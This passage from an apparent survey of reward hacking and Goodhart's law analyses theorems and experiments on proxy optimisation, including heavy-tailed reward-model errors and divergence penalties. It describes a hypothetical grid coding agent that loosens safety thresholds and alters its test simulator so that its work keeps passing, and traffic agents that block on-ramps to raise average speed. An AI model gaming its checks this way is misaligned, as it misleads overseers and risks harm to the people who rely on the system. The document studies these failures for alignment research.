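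A starting point in that range also makes it easier for evidence to change someone's mind. Suppose an experimental result is five times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Someone who began at 50 percent should drop to about 17 percent, while someone who began at 99 percent should drop only to about 95. The second person would need several more independent results like it before seriously doubting the claim.

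## Theorems about proxies that leave something out

None of those arguments shows how large a difference to expect, or when pursuing a wrong goal would do more harm than good. Some researchers have tried to answer the second question mathematically. They assume a simple kind of proxy, one that ignores some of the things people care about, and prove what happens when an agent pursues it.

### A shared budget and an incomplete list

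Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of numbers, each measuring one feature that people care about. True utility, U, measures how good a state is and rises whenever any feature rises. The features compete for limited resources. Each state s has a cost C(s), which also rises with every feature, and the agent can reach only states where C(s) ≤ 0. Each feature also has a lower bound. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. The model assumes only that the agent eventually pushes the proxy as high as resources allow, by whatever route.

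Their first theorem is that if the agent settles in some state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. Otherwise, the agent could lower an unmentioned feature slightly, which would free some resources without affecting the proxy, and use those resources to increase a mentioned feature. That would raise the proxy, so the agent can't yet have reached the maximum.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20, and the system may well pass through it, because the proxy is higher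 there than at the start. But the system will continue until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.1.

However, neglecting a feature isn't always a mistake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the outcome in their first theorem "may not even be suboptimal". The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example in which neglecting a feature leads to the best available outcome. True utility is x + 2y, x and y can add up to at most 5, and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x, so someone who cared about both would also choose only y.

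Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore need another condition, *compactness*, to guarantee harm. It requires the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u to be closed and bounded for every utility level u. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or push utility below u. Neth's second case fails this condition because one can keep lowering x and raising y forever without leaving the set.

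By their second theorem, compactness is necessary and sufficient for incomplete proxies to cause arbitrarily great harm. If it holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, maximising the proxy eventually drives true utility down to u or below, provided that the lower bound of an unmentioned feature is low enough. Compactness doesn't depend on where the lower bounds are, so the theorem doesn't guarantee harm in a world where features can fall only so far.

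Their own example doesn't show unlimited harm either, although they write that it meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires cost to rise with every feature, but the example's cost is a sum of squares, which rises again once a feature drops below zero. Making well-being negative would use resources, so the recommender gains nothing from it. The total stops falling at 14.1 wherever the lower bounds are.

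### One proxy, two starting points

Neth gives a smaller example that shows why the lower bounds matter. People care about two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true utility is x + y. Limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64.

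An agent that maximises x will reduce y to zero. The constraint is then 2ˣ ≤ 19, so x and true utility both end up at about 4.25. If the world started at (3, 3), utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25, and people would have been better off without the agent. If it started at (2, 2), utility has risen from 4 to 4.25. The agent, the proxy and the final state are the same in both cases, and compactness holds in both, so the only difference is how high utility was at the start.

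The following table shows the most x the agent can get at various levels of y.

| y | Largest feasible x | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Each unit of y the agent gives up yields less x than the one before, and the last yields only 0.08. An agent starting at (2, 2) could first use up the spare resources and reach (4, 2), where true utility is 6. If it then continued to the proxy's maximum, it would lose most of that gain. So an agent can overoptimise and still leave people better off than they were at the start. Whether a proxy does harm depends on whether one compares the result with the starting point, the best point along the way or the ideal.

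The second theorem does apply if y can fall further. If y's lower bound were −1 instead of 0, the agent would finish with a true utility of about 3.3, which is worse than either starting point. With a lower bound of −10, it would finish at about −5.7. The theorem doesn't establish how far y can fall in practice, so it doesn't by itself predict harm.

Neth also objects that compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a floor. We can map x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. The agent would behave the same way, and people starting at (3, 3) would still end up in a state they like less, but compactness would no longer hold. This is a fair criticism of compactness as an account of when proxies fail, but a weaker one of the theorem, which is about unlimited losses that can't happen if utility has a floor.

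### Balance

Neth proposes two replacements for compactness. One, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. The first theorem then implies that an agent that maximises the proxy can't end up in such a state. Minimal Balance is a modest condition, and it holds in the example from both starting points, since the best state has y at 3.32. But it guarantees only that the agent falls short of the highest feasible true utility. In the example, the shortfall is about 2.4.

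*Actual Balance* compares the result with the starting state. It holds when some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. This is true at (3, 3), where the best achievable value with y at zero is 4.25, but not at (2, 2). When the condition holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start. The condition requires only a ranking of states, not a measure of how much better one is than another.

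To make the condition plausible, Neth describes a university department that uses its number of publications as a proxy for research success. The department might benefit from accepting slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them. But if significance drops to its minimum, no number of papers will make up for the loss.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. By the first theorem, the agent will minimise the feature, and Actual Balance is the condition that minimising it is worse than doing nothing. The mathematics is sound, but the result applies to a given case only if the condition is true there. The condition is very plausible for a feature like breathable air, because no increase in economic output would compensate people for having none. A proxy that left out air would therefore be disastrous if an agent maximised it fully. The condition is much less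 plausible for the elegance of a program's comments, which most people would happily give up for code that works.

### Getting out in time

All of these results concern the long run. The agent can approach the maximum by any route and at any speed, so the results don't establish how much optimisation it takes before true utility starts to fall. Neth acknowledges this, but thinks it would be foolish to hope that proxies won't fail in our lifetimes. AI systems often undergo heavy optimisation in training, and people may deploy them on a huge scale. That is a reason to take the long-run results seriously, though heavy optimisation doesn't necessarily bring a system close to the limit they describe.

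The theorems also assume that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that outcomes can be much better when it does. One remedy is an agent that doesn't change the features the proxy leaves out. In Neth's example, an agent that starts at (3, 3) and has to keep y at 3 can only use up spare resources, so any gain on the proxy also raises true utility, which reaches 6.58.

Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At each step, the human includes the features with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning those that add most to true utility for a given increase in resources used. At (4, 2), an extra bit of y takes far fewer resources than an extra bit of x, so the human would switch the proxy from x to y. The agent would then trade x for y and move back towards the best state, and the human would have to intervene again before it went past. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that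 this improves true utility as long as the agent doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the human to keep up. If the agent may waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The human can reach the best state by combining the two remedies and always including both the most and the least sensitive features.

Neth replies that these remedies require the measurements people lacked when they turned to a proxy. Someone who can't measure beauty can't easily tell an agent to keep it constant, or work out how much a bit more of it would be worth. A less demanding strategy is to watch how things are going overall and stop when they get worse. Neth finds this plausible for public policy, and for AI if the system lets people switch it off. But the damage may show up late, or have another cause. Neth concludes that the problem of proxy failure is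 "quite robust".

That seems right for a feature that nobody can assess even roughly, but people can assess many features on a small scale. An experienced programmer, for example, can tell whether code is maintainable but can't read the millions of samples that training produces. A few hundred carefully reviewed samples would be far too few to train on, but could be enough to show that a proxy has stopped working. So how robust the problem is depends partly on whether the unmentioned features are impossible to judge or just too slow to judge in every sample.

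### Features that come together

The most questionable assumption is that the agent can vary each feature separately, subject only to the budget. A real agent's actions usually affect many features at once. Among states that are easy to reach, many of the things people value rise and fall together, and the more of them a proxy includes, the harder it is to raise those without raising the rest. For example, it is difficult to write a program that passes thorough tests, runs fast and is easy to extend, yet is useless to the person who asked for it.

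A small change to Neth's example shows how much difference this can make. If the agent cannot bring y below half of x, the most x it can get is 4, with y at 2. True utility is then 6, the same as at (3, 3) and much better than at (2, 2). The agent still maximises a proxy that leaves out y, but doing so no longer causes harm from either starting point.

Defenders of the model can reply that a more capable agent has more actions to choose from, and that some of them may separate features that had always gone together. If so, the amount of error a proxy can have and still work well enough shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. But developers often learn proxies from human feedback, and better AI may also learn better proxies. The outcome then depends on whether the proxy's error shrinks faster than the tolerable amount does. The theorems can't show which shrinks faster, because they assume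 the agent fully controls every feature from the start.

The model also assumes trade-offs, because cost rises with every feature. It is therefore useful for working out what happens if trade-offs are unavoidable, but it can't show that they are. It also doesn't meet the requirements that Kovarik and colleagues set for a model that could inform arguments about extinction, since "community well-being" in the recommendation example is only a number in a list.

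### How much a safe proxy has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to be safe, without using a list of features. It considers objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

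The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two benchmarks. The first is the best result achievable by a plan made without knowledge of the environment or of what people want. For example, a robot running an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result when a highly capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. The paper assumes that this is much worse, because such an agent would rearrange the world for no good reason.

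A proxy that keeps an agent above the threshold must then satisfy

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D

The left-hand side is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. D grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances.

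The formula divides by p because designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If there are a thousand equally likely environments, each allowing a completely different set of outcomes, a proxy that ranks one safe outcome at the top doesn't help in the 999 where that outcome is impossible. The proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest among the possible ones in nearly every environment, so it needs roughly a thousand times as much information.

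*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* applies this to a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts down to protect itself, so the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Designers could rule out either trick once they had thought of it, but there are too many others to list. The paper suggests that describing a single outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

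This estimate confuses the information needed to describe a safe outcome fully with the information needed to pick out any safe outcome. By the paper's own analysis, the second depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a million were safe, picking one out would take about 20 bits, even if describing it fully took terabytes. A billion such choices would take about 2.5 gigabytes, which is manageable. The estimate of terabytes might be right if safe outcomes are far rarer, as readable pages are among random strings of letters, but that is an assumption about the world that the theorem doesn't prove.

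The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other. But neural networks are useful largely because they generalise across similar cases. A second version of the theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes and giving every outcome in a group the same reward. The paper argues that this hardly helps, but the argument assumes that whenever one outcome in a group is possible, all of them are. A broad group like "the grid keeps running safely" might be achievable in some way in almost every environment. Then p would be close to 1, and the multiplier would almost disappear.

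The paper's result about weaker agents, called *Goldilocks' Law*, is more encouraging. The agent balances the expected proxy reward against a penalty for moving away from a harmless starting policy. When the penalty is heavy, the agent roughly follows the starting policy, with a slight preference for whatever scores better on the proxy. According to the theorem, however few bits the designers can supply, some proxy within that limit, combined with some low level of optimisation pressure, will do better than acting without information. The theorem requires only that some of the harmless starting policies might be better than others.

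This is possible because a weak agent can benefit from what the proxy gets right without reaching the extreme states where the proxy goes badly wrong. A grid agent that can only suggest small changes for engineers to approve might well reduce outages, and it has no way to rewrite the simulator. But the guarantee doesn't establish that every poor proxy is useful to a weak agent, how large the benefit is, or how much pressure is safe.

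### The agent as a maximiser

Nearly all of these theorems assume that the agent maximises the proxy, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call "complete optimization". Neth notes that modelling AI systems as utility maximisers is controversial, but sets the issue aside. Of the five statements in the claim about proxies, the theorems assume that the agent has an objective and that this objective is the proxy. They then establish how bad the results could be.

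Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, relax the assumption. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, but the evaluators measure only some of them. It gives weight λ to the evaluators' reward and weight 1 − λ to what its designers want. They prove that for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, the agent's work is worse than the ideal. When extra effort brings the same diminishing returns on every quality, the agent also puts less than the ideal effort into each unmeasured one. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural feature of such systems, not a correctable bug.

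The guaranteed loss may be small, leaving an agent nearly as good as its designers hoped. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of effort between two equally important qualities, one measured and one not, and each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it. The ideal split is 50 units each, for a total quality of about 14.1. If the evaluators reward the measured quality at its true value and λ is one half, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20 and achieves about 13.4, a loss of 5 percent. An agent that maximized only the reward would put nothing into the unmeasured quality and achieve 10. Wang and Huang add that the effect weakens when work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

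They also argue that giving an agent more tools makes the problem worse without limit. Ten tools can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred in 4,950, so they expect evaluators to check a shrinking share of what matters. That is plausible, but it doesn't imply that the loss keeps growing. If the evaluators in the square-root example measured only one quality in a hundred, the loss would be about half a percent, because the agent would still divide most of its effort sensibly among the other ninety-nine. The loss would grow if designers concentrated the same total reward on ever fewer qualities, but nothing in the model requires them to.

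Networks learn gradually rather than maximising a reward exactly, so the effect of a proxy also depends on the route that training takes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning that makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. It compares training on the true reward with training on a proxy that is identical except that it gives a mediocre output a low score. With the true reward, training can make the mediocre output more likely and then stall for an arbitrarily long time. The proxy prevents this, so the network can achieve a high true reward much sooner. An exact maximiser would choose the best output immediately under either reward.

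Developers usually freeze a network's weights after training and then deploy it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* acknowledges that such a network doesn't explicitly optimise an objective when people use it, and leaves open when it would be safe. The theorems describe a real danger if the network has learned to pursue the proxy and is capable enough to find extreme ways of doing so. If it has instead learned habits that scored well in training, the theorems don't apply directly, however incomplete the training signal was.

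## Theorems about proxies that correlate with the goal

The theorems so far concern proxies that ignore something people care about. A proxy can also take everything into account and simply get some cases wrong, as a careful human rater might. The model behind regressional Goodhart, a true value plus noise, covers such mistakes if the noise can take any form. Researchers write it as

M = G + ξ

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between the proxy score M and the true value G. They have worked out what happens to G as a process selects harder and harder for M. The answer depends on how large the discrepancy can get and on which outputs it favours.

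### Two imperfect graders

The first grader adds noise to every score. Quality and noise are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As before, an output that scores m has an expected true quality of m/2, so selecting for higher scores keeps raising expected quality.

Another grader scores 999 outputs in 1,000 at exactly their true quality, which follows the same bell curve. The remaining one wrongly gets between 50 and 150 extra points, whatever its quality. A developer uses each grader for *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model writes n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows the average true quality of the output kept.

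| n | Error-free grader | Grader with bell-curve noise | Grader with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

Among 10 outputs, there is only a 1 percent chance that any has the bonus, so the grader with rare errors is almost perfect. Among 10,000 outputs, about ten have the bonus, and one of those ten wins almost regardless of its quality. Overoptimisation sets in at about 150 outputs, and by 10,000 the winner is about as good as an output picked at random. Overoptimisation never occurs with the noisy grader, even though that grader is wrong about every output.

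### Heavy and light tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, trace the difference to the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. A bell curve has a light tail. A power law, under which the chance of exceeding x shrinks only like 1/x³ or some other power, has a heavy one. Apart from one theorem, they assume that G and ξ are independent. They keep the top-scoring fraction of outputs, shrink that fraction towards zero, and get different results for different pairs of distributions:

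- If both follow bell curves, the correlation between M and G within the top fraction goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and G keeps rising.
- If G lies between 0 and 1 and ξ has an exponential distribution, G rises and then levels off. With an average discrepancy of 0.1, it levels off at about 0.9.
- If G lies between 0 and 1 and ξ follows a power law, G rises and then drops back to the average it would have had without any selection.
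- If both follow power laws, selection keeps working when G has the heavier tail and backfires when ξ has a much heavier one.

Intuitively, a very high score requires an extreme value in one of its components, and the heavier-tailed component is more likely to have one. In the power-law cases, M and G can become negatively correlated among the top scores. A worse output needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and under a power law larger errors tend to exceed it by more, so the highest scores go to slightly worse outputs.

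*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the possible outcomes by what happens to the expected value of the goal as selection grows stronger without limit.

| Regime | What happens in the limit |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The goal approaches its maximum and the proxy stays informative |
| Benign | The goal approaches its maximum, though its correlation with the proxy among top scores goes to zero |
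| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a case strong whenever M and G are negatively correlated among the top scores. That includes the case where G only drops back to average, which is labeled weak in this table.

Results about the limit can also mislead about the amounts of selection people would actually use. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law examples, the harm begins only when the process keeps fewer than about one candidate in four million. The opposite problem arises with the grader that makes rare large errors. It counts as benign in the theory because its errors never exceed 150 points, while true quality has no upper limit. Quality does eventually recover, to about 3.8 for the best of a billion outputs, but that doesn't help someone who samples 10,000.

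### Errors that depend on quality

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in these results, because graders probably make different mistakes about good outputs than about bad ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop it for the case where G and ξ jointly follow a bell curve. For a high threshold m, the expected goal among outputs that score above m is then roughly

m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / Var(M)

where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance. With equal variances and no covariance, this gives m/2 again. The term in brackets is also the covariance between G and M, so under this assumption selection helps without limit whenever the proxy correlates positively with the goal to begin with. There is no turning point.

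The abstract of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the conclusion to light-tailed errors in general, which goes too far, as a counterexample in the paper shows. Quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the grader's score is quality plus error. The error is zero for outputs more than one standard deviation from average quality. For the rest, it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The errors therefore have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. A score of 10 still almost certainly belongs to a mediocre output, because an error of five standard deviations is far more common than a quality ten standard deviations above average. As selection increases, expected quality tends to 1 (the paper puts the limit at 0), whereas it would grow without limit if the light-tailed errors were independent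 of quality.

Something similar can happen with problems that have right and wrong answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) assumes that a grader's scores follow one bell curve for correct answers and another for wrong ones. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, best-of-n accuracy first improves and then gets worse. The turnover comes at roughly

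n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are the standard deviations. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, the turnover is at about 7 samples. If they differ by 0.25, it is at about 3,000. So a developer would have to know the spread of the scores quite precisely to predict when best-of-n stops paying.

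When the discrepancy between proxy and goal is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal, selecting on the proxy can push the goal far below its average. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the discrepancy is largest for the worst outputs, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the discrepancy has the lighter of two power-law tails, the reverse of the pattern when the discrepancy is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the loss can be unlimited even when the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality. Their construction requires that outputs can be arbitrarily bad and that the discrepancy's tail gets heavier as outputs get worse.

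El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes shift towards whatever the system shows them. Across 100,000 candidate systems, estimated and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The candidate with the highest estimate has a true satisfaction score of 986, while the best available score is 56,539. They say that a simulation this simple is not compelling evidence about practice, but it does show that choosing the highest estimate can give a result far below the best, even with a correlation of 0.8.

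### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers know that reward models make mistakes on unfamiliar outputs, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback they usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Training maximises

expected M − β × D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability that the starting model produces output x, P(x) is the same probability for the new model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the two models behave identically.

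Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the starting model's scores have a heavy tail and a finite average. For any average score, however high, and any divergence from the starting model, however small, some model achieves that score within that divergence. Suppose the starting model's chance of scoring above x is 1/x³, so that it scores above a million once in a billion billion responses. A new model that scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score about 15 points higher. Its divergence is only about 0.0003, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the change in probability, and few of the new model's responses are affected.

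If the extreme scores come from errors and true quality has a light tail, the new model is hardly better than the one training started with. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, but the name overstates the result. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post about the same idea, explains that unlimited harm does not follow from the assumptions. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence will both grow, and quality may then grow too. They are more pessimistic if developers cap the divergence at a fixed value.

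When the tails are light and the errors are independent of quality, the penalty works. The best model under the penalty multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(M/β) = e^(G/β) × e^(ξ/β). The factor e^(ξ/β) doesn't favour any level of quality over another, so training improves quality just as an error-free reward would. If quality has no upper limit, it grows without limit as β shrinks.

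Kwa and colleagues then examined the tails of the score distributions of real reward models. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short responses from a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. An automated search for sequences that would fool the reward model also found nothing dangerous. The best sequence scored only about 2 points above average and was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only 0.02. Scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were more ambiguous. A search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible outputs, and the tail of the scores is only indirect evidence about the tail of the errors.

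These results are puzzling because independent, light-tailed errors should prevent overoptimisation, yet other researchers have measured it in reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. That seems the most natural explanation, and it makes the light tails less informative than they first appear, because they rule out the trick with one response in 100,000 but not mediocre outputs that the reward model overrates.

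Best-of-n sampling can't inflate the proxy score in that way. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), its expected proxy score grows no faster than a power of log n for a broad class of reward distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones. But the bound doesn't limit how much of that score is error, and best-of-10,000 in the first table lost nearly all its value.

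### Proxies that can never mislead

Another approach is to require a proxy to be safe however an agent optimises it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *hackable* if one *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, and *unhackable* otherwise.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, even though two clean rooms are better than one. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot definitely cleans or definitely doesn't clean each room. Any plan that does better on this proxy cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms,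 so even if it leaves the kitchen dirty, it cleans at least as many rooms in total.

If the robot can act at random, the second reward fails too. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores higher on it than one that always cleans the kitchen, but achieves half as much. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that treat all policies as equal. The same holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. If the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some other unhackable proxy always exists.

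This theorem is extremely general, but its conclusion is weak. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. A reward for washing dishes is hackable because a robot that ignored the dishes and solved climate change would score badly, despite doing more good. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

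### Running into the boundary

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path a policy follows during optimisation. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a many-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The angle between the true and proxy directions measures how much the two rewards disagree.

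If the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving straight towards more proxy reward also increases true reward. True reward can start to fall when the policy reaches the boundary and has to slide along a face instead. Similarly, someone who wants to get as far north-east as possible but follows a rule to go east will make progress until they reach a fence that runs south-south-east. Following the fence takes them slightly further east, but they lose more by going south than they gain. Proxy reward rises less per step on each later face than on the one before, so the risk of a turn that lowers true reward increases with optimisation pressure.

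Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, with randomly chosen true rewards and proxies at various angles to them. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and later fell by some amount. In the rest, it never fell after rising, which is hard to reconcile with a law that every proxy eventually fails. But real designers don't choose rewards at random, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

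The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. If the designers know that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, they should stop when a step gains less than sin θ times as much proxy reward as a step of the same length straight in the proxy direction. In the fence example, θ is 45 degrees and sin θ is 0.71. A step along the fence gains only 0.38 times as much as a step straight in the proxy direction, so the walker should stop at the fence. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents any fall in true reward. If each step gains less than the one before, the rule also picks the stopping point on the route that gives the most true reward in the worst case within θ.

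In their experiments the rule always prevented a fall, but it lost on average between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as *any* possible true reward within the angle could fall, even if most would still rise. If the designers underestimate θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome can be as bad as without the rule.

### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

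In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) think Skalse and colleagues' standard is too strict to be useful. In practice, they say, designers picture some ordinary behaviour and choose a measure that tracks the goal across it. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes given how people normally drive. But in a traffic simulation, cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while everyone else waited. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that a proxy correlate positively with the true reward under a *base policy*, such as normal driving. They call the proxy hackable if maximising it yields less true reward than the base policy does.

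Their main theorem gives a minimum for the true reward of any new policy that never does anything the base policy never does:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

Both gains are relative to the base policy, each in standard deviations of its own reward under that policy, and r is the correlation. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there.

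A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how the bound works. A model gives one of three answers:

| Answer | Original probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The average quality is 0.74, and the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.88. Yet a model that maximises the proxy always gives C, the worst answer. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees this model a quality of only about 0.37, because the model differs so much from the original. The theorem guarantees at least 0.83 for a model that always gives A. Maximising the guaranteed quality instead of the proxy therefore leads to the right answer. Computing the guarantee requires knowing the correlation, but not the quality of any particular answer.

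Penalizing chi-squared divergence also prevents the trick that gets around the KL penalty, because chi-squared divergence grows with the factor by which a response's probability changes, rather than with the logarithm of that factor. The model that scored above a million once in 100,000 responses had a KL divergence of about 0.0003 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings where maximising the proxy was known to do damage. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy prioritised saving money over the patient's health. The base policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand, and optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599 thousand. With a KL penalty on individual actions, the true reward was −73.4 thousand, no better than the base policy's, but a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together raised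 it to −47.6 thousand. In a language-model test, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, the chi-squared penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty.

These results are encouraging but have two limitations. First, the figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers can't look up in practice. Second, a penalty can prevent harm and still fall well short of the goal. In a simulation of pandemic policy, the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

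### Finding out which case applies

In all these theorems, the effect of selection depends on the shape of the errors. Even *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which calls its main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", lists steady improvement as one of four possible outcomes. The others are a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a recovery, and an immediate decline. So the theorems don't support the claim that every proxy eventually does harm, or the claim that a proxy is safe if it correlates well with the goal.

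Maier and colleagues use these tails to argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Nobody can write the goal down as a formula, so nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy either. They add that the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves unconstrained, which makes the strong regime "a plausible default". But they acknowledge that the results they rely on cover only specific families of distributions. Most of those results also assume independence, and dependence can change the outcome whatever the tails are. Ignorance about the discrepancy is therefore a good reason to distrust a proxy, but not evidence for any particular regime.

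Proxy scores alone can't show whether a proxy matches the goal. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with two imaginary worlds that produce the same reports and proxy scores but different true outcomes. A learner that never checks the outcomes will behave identically in both. People can often review a sample of outputs to find out which world they are in, as they can when a proxy omits features of the goal.

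Which outputs developers check matters a great deal. If the developer with the rare-error grader reviews 100 random outputs, there is a 90 percent chance that none has the bonus and that score and quality agree perfectly. If the developer instead reviews the ten highest-scoring outputs out of 10,000, nearly all will have the bonus. A crude remedy can then work. Capping every score at 3 and choosing at random among ties would raise the average quality of the top-scoring output out of 10,000 from 0.1 to about 1.9.

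These checks work only for the amount of selection already applied, and only if the reviewers don't share the grader's mistakes. The formal guarantees have the same weakness. Karwowski and colleagues' guarantee requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true goal, and Laidlaw and colleagues' requires the correlation between them. Both quantities depend on the true goal, so someone has to estimate them by judging real behaviour.

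## Measured curves of reward-model overoptimisation

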